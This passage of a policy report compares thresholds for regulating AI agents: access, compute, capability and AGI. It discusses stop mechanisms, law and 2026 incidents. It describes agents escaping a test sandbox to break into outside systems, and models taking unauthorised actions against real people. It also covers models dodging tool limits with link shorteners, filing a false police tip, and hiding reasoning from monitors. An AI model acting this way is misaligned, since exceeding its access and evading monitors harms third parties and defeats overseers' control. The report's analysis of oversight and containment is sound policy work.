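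Stopping an agent can also take longer than it seems, because it may be running on several computers or have handed work to other agents. Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the agent's credentials. Blocking credentials is a good approach because it doesn't require finding every copy of the agent, but it works only if the agent hasn't obtained other credentials.

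A law could base its threshold directly on exposure, meaning how much a system could do before staff could stop it. For example, a company might need an automatic cut-off for any system that could pay out $10,000, or alter 1,000 customer records, in that time. The company could comply by slowing the agent down, lowering its spending limit or improving its alarms, whichever was cheapest. Inspectors could check the figures with an unannounced drill. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) already recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a problem and gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

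### Why stopping does not undo

When somebody presses Stop on the laboratory agent, the software cancels what the agent is doing, but an injection already under way on the instrument finishes. This is probably the right design for an instrument, and the wasted sample is a small loss. Stopping too late would matter more if the agent had just sent a customer's medical history to the wrong address.

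Revoking the shop assistant's payment access likewise prevents further refunds but doesn't recover the $44,000. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that people have meaningful control over irreversible decisions only if they can prevent or limit them beforehand. A good stop button therefore doesn't justify letting an agent publish a model's parameters or delete the only copy of a file by itself.

Companies can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the shop held each refund for 12 hours, staff who noticed the trick after eight hours could cancel every fraudulent payment. A delay like this is often less trouble than approving refunds individually, because staff only have to act when something goes wrong. Backups make changes to records reversible too. A threshold could take such measures into account by counting only the actions that nobody could still reverse when the system stopped.

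### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and many systems used in hiring and medicine are included. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must also suspend it if there is reason to think it poses certain serious risks.

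These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds important gaps in the Act, which doesn't specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. It also doesn't clearly define "safe state". Article 14 applies based on a system's purpose, so it doesn't cover most AI shopping assistants, however fast they can spend money.

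Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping an AI system. South Korea provides for an emergency shutdown, but only when a government agency requests it. In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July 2026, but Perez found no AI-specific American law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

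Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, using two language models from different companies to classify them. In about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop seemed possible in principle, legal authority was usually missing for harms such as deepfakes and biased scoring, while the technical means were usually missing for agents and physical harms. The language models may have misclassified some incidents, but the difference makes sense. Giving an official the power to halt an agent achieves little if the company that runs it has never built a way to stop it.

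### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document will guide model development from 2027. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, the code's four central constraints are that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors.

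In Microsoft's code of conduct, the constraint on scope covers what a model may start, and the one on shutdown covers whether it can be interrupted. These constraints describe how Microsoft wants its models to behave. They aren't thresholds, because neither has a set trigger point and the code attaches no legal duty to them. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code covers the company's in-house AI, which leaves out agents that other companies build on other models.

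Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also treats resistance to control as a dangerous capability. It tracks whether a model could undermine human control so much that people could no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Testing for this is important because an off switch is of little use if the system can disable it. But a model that doesn't resist shutdown can also keep running if the only employee who knows how to stop it is away.

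### McKee's test

Rosenbacke and colleagues make much the same point about Microsoft's code. They call its shutdown rule the right one for the machine, but ask who holds the switch and who decides to use it. Their definition of control provides a useful test, which this report calls McKee's test after co-author Martin McKee of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. An identifiable person must be able to detect that something is badly wrong, challenge whoever made the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act.

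A company that says someone has the authority to stop its system must name that person, give the date the arrangement began, and supply a number that someone else can measure. It must also show that it has used or tested the stop, or admit that it hasn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as an unproven claim. They add that the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before a stop was needed.

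The shop with the overnight refunds would fail. Nobody is watching at night to detect the trick. An employee who thinks the refund limit is too high may have no way to challenge it. The manager can stop the payments but can't reverse them. The shop could fix most of this in a week by connecting an alarm to somebody's phone, giving that person access to the payment settings, and holding refunds until morning.

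The reason for the question about having something to lose is less obvious, but a case that Perez describes illustrates it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside him. He died ten days later. The escalator was easy to stop and everybody had the authority to stop it, but nobody in particular was responsible for doing so.

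McKee's test was designed mainly for the leading AI laboratories, though it is also meant for hospitals and factories. It doesn't set a level at which duties begin, so it can't replace a threshold, but it would work well as a duty that a threshold triggers. A company whose agent exceeded a certain level of exposure would have to answer the test's four questions and retest its means of stopping the agent every few months. One named person can't cover an agent that runs around the clock, so the rule should also require a deputy on each shift.

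### When a sudden stop does damage

One objection is that stopping a system can be more dangerous than letting it run. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent. Stopping an escalator without warning can injure its riders. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could leave some patients' records missing from both the old database and the new one.

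Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, the machine-safety standard that Perez cites, defines three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. A company could stop an agent in equivalent ways, by revoking every credential immediately, letting the agent finish or cancel its current transaction first, or pausing it with its memory intact so that investigators can see what it was doing.

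A stop can also be too broad. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. Companies that can stop one customer, tool or task at a time have less reason to hesitate than those that can only switch everything off.

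The objection is therefore a good reason to plan and rehearse stops, including how the work continues without the agent and who decides when it may restart. But it doesn't justify running an agent that nobody can safely stop. If the hospital can't interrupt the transfer without losing data, it should move the records in small batches or keep a person in charge.

People who must answer for failing to stop a system also have an incentive to stop it too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this incentive by judging decisions on the evidence available at the time, not their outcomes. That protection should cover a manager who halts a harmless agent as well as one who lets a harmful agent continue.

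### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval can also turn into a habit of clicking "yes". If 2,000 of the shop's daily conversations led to a refund request and a proper check took three minutes, approvals would take 100 hours of staff time a day. The shop would be tempted to hire just one reviewer, who couldn't check every request properly. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews get worse when requests are too frequent or reviewers have too little time. Even a conscientious reviewer may lack the visibility, expertise, authority or practical capacity to act that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists as requirements for the job.

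Frequent checks help much less if the review is poor. In the illustration with 1,620 actions, a reviewer who caught nine out of ten serious errors would reduce the chance of at least one serious error getting through from 80 per cent to 15 per cent. If the reviewer caught only half, the chance would be 56 per cent.

One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. The shop could let its assistant pay small refunds, which are held until morning, and send only the large or unusual ones to an employee. Similarly, approving the laboratory agent's whole series of experiments at once replaces dozens of routine clicks with one decision that deserves attention, and the budget limits what can go wrong afterwards.

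Regulators can also measure whether reviewers actually check the proposals they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A reviewer who approves 2,000 refunds a day in two seconds each is unlikely to be reading them. The paper also suggests inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking them before they take effect, to see whether reviewers notice. If reviewers approve most of them, the agent is in practice working at A3, regardless of its settings, and the company should have the duties that come with A3.

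## Whether limits on access hold as capability grows

The online shop's $25 refund limit is useful only if its assistant can't raise it. That is a safe assumption about ordinary customer-service software. A much more capable assistant might find a flaw in the payment software or talk an employee into sharing a password, and the shop's permission inventory would then be wrong.

This worry leads to a general argument against access-based thresholds:

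1. An access-based threshold classifies a system by the limits that people have set on it.
2. The classification is accurate only while the system stays within those limits.
3. A system stays within a limit either because it can't get round it or because it doesn't try.
4. Greater capability makes a system better at getting round limits, and developers can't yet guarantee that it won't try.
5. Past some level of capability, a system's official limits are therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

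The first three steps are hard to deny, and the fourth has good support. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking. The main dispute is over the move from step 4 to step 5, which assumes that limits won't improve as fast as the systems they are supposed to contain.

Narayanan and Kapoor rejected that assumption in their AI Snake Oil essay, arguing that people can limit AI's power "regardless of capability level". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to go far beyond human ability, disagrees. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group accepts that monitoring and restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because they buy time to find something better. But it compares relying on them later to running an intelligence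 agency on computer security alone. However good its passwords, the agency still has to find out whether its employees are working for the other side. Similarly, developers of very advanced AI would have to make sure that it doesn't try to break its limits in the first place.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release. The same month, agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm.

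The agents at OpenAI got round a limit, but those in the UK test faced no such limit because AISI had deliberately given them open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had considered this an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. So growing capability can undermine an access-based threshold even if a system never evades a limit, because the same permission becomes more dangerous.

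AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models never did in 44 runs between them. The numbers are small, and a faulty task description affected some runs. Still, a threshold based only on internet access would have applied equally to all seven models.

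AISI later recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models. A regulator therefore shouldn't count a model's own judgement as one of the limits on that model.

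Limits can also fail through human error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the incidents, which happened in January and was not discovered until August. Until then, an inventory of the system's permissions would have contained the same mistake.

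The most recent evidence comes from company staff. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen anonymous sources described debates about this and said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. Their accounts are good evidence of what people close to the models fear, but they don't show how often the limits failed.

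The tests at OpenAI and AISI also ran with some of the usual safeguards turned off, so they probably overstate the risk from products on sale. OpenAI found afterwards that its standard ChatGPT set-up could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but a company that ran a hundred times as many agents could still expect about as many break-ins as before.

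### Enforcing limits outside the model

One reply is that developers and deployers can enforce limits without relying on the model to behave well. In October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Its testers must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's account largely supports them, since the company already had software to monitor its models' reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. However, the isolated environment failed even though OpenAI had tested it beforehand.

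A limit enforced from outside a system doesn't depend on the system's restraint, but it still has to withstand the system's abilities. This is a particular problem in cybersecurity, where developers use software to contain models that are very good at finding flaws in software. Disconnecting the system from the network would be more reliable, but a refund assistant needs some connection to work. The shop's best option is probably to have its payment company enforce the $25 limit on the payment company's own computers, using an account that the assistant can't change.

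### Several limits at once

Developers can also use several limits, so that another holds if one fails. Suppose a system has to defeat three limits to do serious damage, and each fails in one attempt out of ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one attempt in a thousand. But limits often share a weakness, such as an administrator's password. If one attempt in fifty defeats all three at once for that reason, the overall risk is at least 2 per cent, or 20 times higher.

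A more capable system may also weaken every limit at the same time. If each limit failed in half of all attempts instead of a tenth, it would fail five times as often, but all three would fail together 125 times as often, in 12.5 per cent of attempts. Layers of protection are very effective while each one usually stops the system, but they lose much of their value once it often gets through.

One layer, monitoring, may already be getting weaker. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra outperforms earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading version of it. A spending limit at the payment company would still work then, because it doesn't depend on knowing the model's reasoning.

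Kapoor and Narayanan have become more cautious. In September they wrote that control isn't a solved problem and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. They are "cautiously optimistic" that this can keep pace. This position is more convincing than their earlier claim, but it makes the disputed step depend on how much companies actually spend.

### Whether companies have reason to be careful

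Narayanan and Kapoor had counted on business incentives to keep AI supervised. They now admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned managers about inadequate monitoring months before the break-in. Managers reportedly told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

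The incentives were stronger after the incident. OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run of one kind on hold, at what it called significant cost. But Görgen reports that the company admitted to another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it announced new safeguards.

Kapoor and Narayanan want legislators to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This would help. A legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law. But liability works only if somebody discovers the harm. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. Other legal pressure is still weak. On 29 September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House that recommends outside audits, but the auditors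 would report to each company's board.

### How access can grow without any evasion

Suppose the technical problem were solved and no system ever broke a limit. People could still give systems too much access.

Competition is one reason limits on access may not hold. If one shop's AI assistant pays refunds instantly and another's waits for an employee's approval, customers may prefer the first. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users of AI, rather than the most cautious, will determine how fast it spreads. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this use spread largely without their institutions' involvement.

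AI companies are under similar pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Both companies were also preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI compromised by releasing Astra broadly but initially restricting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

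Competition is a good reason to put access-based thresholds into law. If every shop needs an audit before its assistant can pay out $100,000 a day, a careful shop doesn't lose business to a careless one by getting the audit. The law gives careful shops less protection against competitors in countries without the rule.

Another problem is that developers use their models before anyone outside can inspect them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using a model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. An agent working on a developer's own research may have more dangerous access than any customer's agent, since it could reach the code used to train its successors.

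Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the systems most likely to cross a threshold may be the ones outsiders can't see. Some rules deliberately exclude unreleased systems. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI covered them, but the final version exempted them. Mills reports that a proposal to keep future frontier models for internal use only is under discussion. If companies adopted it, outsiders would be unable to see even more systems. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

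An access-based threshold can cover internal use if it treats the developer as a deployer and applies from the day staff first connect a model to company systems. Enforcing it would be difficult because inspectors would need to see some of the company's most closely guarded projects. Leaders from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a proposal for an institution that could convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. The institution would need the same information, and companies currently decide, for the most part, whether to provide it.

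Access limits are harder still to enforce on downloadable models, because the developer no longer controls permissions. Whoever downloads one decides what to connect it to and can often remove its safeguards. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents in its July tests. A law could still impose an access-based threshold on companies that deploy such models, but criminals would ignore it. Governments can reduce the risk of criminal use by requiring capability tests before models are published and by helping likely targets improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise defences, which they consider urgent in cybersecurity.

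### When a capability threshold is needed as well

The argument from evasion shows that a rule cannot rely on access alone for every system, but it is a much weaker objection to access-based thresholds for ordinary business software. The refund assistant can lose the shop's money while staying within its permissions, and those permissions are a good basis for deciding how closely to supervise it. Legislators also need a capability threshold to identify the models for which a list of permissions is no longer enough.

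OpenAI already combines capability and access in its own rules. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and testing where the model uses tools, but only if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, the requirement extends to any use with tools.

A law could go further and rate the limits themselves. Testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist experts with specified tools. A limit on an AI system could similarly be rated by the most capable model that had tried and failed to get past it. A company that switched to a more capable model would have to retest the limit or count everything behind the limit as within the system's reach. The shop that replaced its assistant's model without changing any permissions would have to check that the $25 limit still held. OpenAI's test agents would have counted as having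 internet access until the company showed that its isolation could contain a model that capable.

Like other capability tests, these ratings would show only the least a model can do. They would also stop being useful if the best models could get around every practical limit on their access. Any system built on such a model would then be rated as having almost unlimited reach, whatever its settings, and regulators would have to decide whether anyone should run it based on its capability alone.

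## Four cases, and what each threshold means for policy

This section applies the candidate thresholds to four cases from 2026, which involve a cheap model, some unreleased ones, a flagship product and a free download. Here, AGI means a system that matches a well-educated adult in all areas, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, and the compute threshold is the EU's 10^25 operations. The capability threshold is the level at which the leading companies' policies call for special safeguards. The access-based threshold is an illustration. A system crosses it if, before staff could stop it, it could pay out $10,000, alter 1,000 customer records, or send 100 forms or messages to strangers.

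### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled in the form, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but had not told it to avoid forms.

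The notification email went to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's less capable models and nobody calls it AGI, so an AGI threshold wouldn't apply. Neither would a capability threshold, because writing a false statement takes no rare skill. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether Haiku 4.5 is above the EU threshold. Only the access-based threshold addresses what went wrong. The model could submit forms to strangers without approval, and because detection took 72 days, it could reach 100 submissions by sending fewer than two a day. A permission inventory would have listed this ability, and staff could have blocked it in the browser instead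 of relying on instructions to cover everything.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. In some of these cases the models got past a restriction, so an inventory that listed only their official permissions would have been wrong. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, though with the murder tip this was partly luck. It responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, which limits what the models can reach without changing the models.

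### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are as old as the methods themselves. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not name the algorithms, but said the public faces no immediate threat and the newer US "post-quantum" standards are unaffected.

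US agencies had published two notices on 2 December about the discoveries. One, from three agencies, found no immediate and widespread threat. The other, from the National Security Agency alone, described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a flaw that takes years to exploit still endangers information that must stay secret for decades.

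An access-based threshold is little help here. A model looking for flaws in mathematics needs computing power, but not a bank account, customer records or a live website, and the danger is in the text of its answer. The companies have restricted who can see the findings, but that doesn't limit what the models can access.

Capability is the natural trigger, but whether it applies depends on how each policy is worded. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks might cover breaking a system's encryption, but Anthropic's policy has no cyberattack threshold. A developer also has to secure its test results before it knows whether the model is dangerous, because a successful codebreaking test produces the dangerous result itself. By contrast, testers can judge whether a model could help make a virus without making one.

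The right response also depends on who uses the broken algorithm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published those findings because they affected no systems in use. A rule based only on the model's skill would have treated the July and December discoveries alike.

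### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Executives called Astra AGI, but a regulator with an AGI threshold would have had to choose a definition before it could agree or disagree. The answer was clearer for cybersecurity. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out Critical capability, but on 1 September, according to Axios, it said that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold.

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training compute, but a model this capable almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train. Whether Astra meets the access-based threshold depends on how much access each customer gives it. A student who asks it about the French Revolution gives it almost none, while a bank that connects it to a payment system gives it a great deal. An access-based threshold is therefore a poor way to decide whether OpenAI should release a model with strong hacking skills, because OpenAI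 has to decide before a criminal can connect the model to anything.

### A downloaded Chinese model

The last case is a common practice rather than a single event. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees found that American companies were adopting downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise. The report's examples included Airbnb and DoorDash. A retailer might download one of Alibaba's Qwen models, run it on its own servers, and connect it to customers' orders and refunds.

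The retailer can see how many parameters the model has, but it has to rely on Alibaba for the amount of training data. If the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, it crosses the EU threshold at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^10) ≈ 42 trillion tokens.

Even if the model is above the threshold, the duties fall on Alibaba. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes over a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Teaching a model a shop's returns policy takes a tiny fraction of that.

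Capability tests are easier than usual because anybody can examine a downloadable model without the developer's permission, but acting on the results is harder. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models work only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the US federal government a narrow path to regulating them.

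The retailer, by contrast, is easy to find and knows what it has connected. An access-based threshold also addresses the worry about China more directly than a rule based on a model's nationality. A model on the retailer's own servers can't send customer data abroad without a network connection that allows it. Someone could still have trained hidden behaviour into the model, so it needs testing even with access limits.

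### The verdicts

An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on undisclosed facts.

| Case | AGI | Compute | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | No: Haiku 4.5 is a lesser model | Unknown*: Anthropic doesn't publish the figure | No: a false statement takes no rare skill | Yes: it could submit forms freely, and nobody noticed for 72 days |
| Encryption weaknesses | Unknown*: the models have no published scores | Probably yes*: they are presumably very large | Probably yes*, if the cyber threshold includes codebreaking | Probably no*: the work needs computing power but little else |
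| Release of Astra | Disputed: the answer depends on the definition | Almost certainly yes*: OpenAI hasn't published the figure | Yes: OpenAI says it reached a critical cyber threshold | Depends on what each customer connects |
| Downloaded Chinese model | No: nobody claims it is | Depends on the model*: the amount of training data may be secret | Depends on the model, but anyone can test it | Yes, if it can move enough money or change enough records |

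Every row has an asterisk in the compute column, although training compute is the easiest of these quantities to measure. The developers know their figures and could report them in an afternoon. A reporting duty would remove most of those asterisks, but people would still dispute whether Astra is AGI even if OpenAI published everything it had.

The capability threshold misses the false tip because the tip required almost no skill, and the access threshold misses the encryption weaknesses because the codebreaking required almost no access, so raising or lowering either threshold would not fix the problem.

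### Who has the duty, and when it starts

| | AGI | Compute | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developer | Developer | Developer | Mainly the deployer |
| When it can start | Once someone rules that a system is AGI | Before training | After testing, ideally before release or internal use | When someone connects the system, and after each change |
| What inspectors need | An agreed definition and tests of many abilities | Chip records and training logs | The model, expert testers and secret questions | Permission inventories, logs and drills |
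| Cost to small firms | Almost none | Almost none | Low, unless they build or heavily modify models | Low for limited access, an audit above the threshold |
| What a treaty could verify | Very little | Very large training runs | Test results, if states share access to models | A few specific bans, with difficulty |

A compute threshold burdens small firms the least, because a company that can afford to train a model above it can also afford the paperwork. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10^25 operations takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $14 million.

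An access-based threshold could apply to much smaller businesses, but most would stay below it because their AI systems have limited access. If a shop's assistant can refund $25 in each of 100 daily conversations, it can pay out at most $2,500 a day, and staff have four days to notice a problem before the total reaches $10,000. Staff at a shop with 5,000 conversations a day have less than two hours. The bigger shop has to install an alarm or lower its refund limit, either of which costs less than a full safety evaluation of the model.

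Rules that apply before release can't account for every way a model will later be used, however much testing they require. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy site, compares approving AI models with approving medicines. A drug has a known formula, whereas a model's behavior depends on its fine-tuning, its users, and the other systems it connects to. A regulator that approved Astra in September could not have known what a particular hospital would connect it to in November. Somebody has to check the model again when the hospital connects it, and the hospital is best placed to do that.

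### The unpublished American threshold

The United States has a capability threshold for examining models before release, but the public doesn't know what it is. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm guide, explains that developers can then give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with trusted partners. The original proposal was 90 days. Public release usually follows the partner stage, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. The order describes participation as voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing.

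Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all its customers. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the ban on foreign nationals also covered Anthropic's own staff. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns.

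The directive regulated availability. It applied equally to a foreign student asking for help with an essay and a foreign agency running hundreds of agents. A rule based on access could have let the student carry on, but it would have done little about an agency that concealed its activities.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that companies can no longer treat the framework as voluntary. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and Axios reported the government's approval of a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank interprets the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers, a reasonable inference given the timing. It accepts that the controls may have been legitimate, but is more worried that officials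 working in secret could favour one company, or give one political party early access before an election. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, also criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October it was still unclear which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), which has the same author as the think tank's analysis. Secrecy makes the threshold harder to game, because a developer can't train a model to score just below a level it doesn't know. But the government could get most of this benefit by publishing the level in words and keeping the test questions secret. Developers could then plan, and a court could check whether officials had followed the rule.

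Of the four cases, Astra is the closest to what the framework was designed for. Haiku 4.5 is probably too weak at hacking to qualify. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, so it wouldn't cover the retailer's download. A pre-release review also wouldn't cover a model that a company uses internally and doesn't plan to release, unless the unpublished text provides for such models.

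### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has published its threshold and can now enforce the duties attached to it. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million.

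These powers could settle several of the verdicts in the table, at least for the regulator, since the Commission can demand a developer's training records. They are less useful for the encryption weaknesses, because the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. They also apply to developers rather than to businesses like the retailer, which would have duties as a deployer if it used the model for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk. Ordinary customer service usually isn't one. A European regulator can therefore demand much more information about how Alibaba trained Qwen than about what the retailer has connected it to.

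### What states could check

In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The first signatories were 20 countries and the European Commission, but not the United States or China. By late October, 29 countries supported it.

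Bello objects that states can't act on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that somebody has crossed it. Testers can disagree even about the same models. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it.

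The objection is weaker for a meeting than it would be for a ban, because an unnecessary meeting does little harm. States could agree to convene whenever a developer or a national testing institute can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, which is the standard OpenAI applied to Astra in August. The Shanghai laboratories' disagreement would then be a reason to hold the meeting. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a government that learned of a flaw in widely used encryption might not want to give the details to 29 others, any of which could exploit it. The institution would need a way to tell its members that a model had crossed a threshold without revealing such details.

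Governments have taken some smaller steps. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November Finland, other governments, researchers and leading AI companies promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents.

Compute is the best threshold for a treaty that limits training, and a high limit would be easier to verify than a low one. With the same chips as before, a training run of 10^27 operations over 100 days needs about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw around 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site that large. A run of 10^25 operations over the same period needs only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, so it is much easier to hide. Newer chips reduce these numbers, and developers can spread training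 over several sites, so a treaty would also have to track chip sales.

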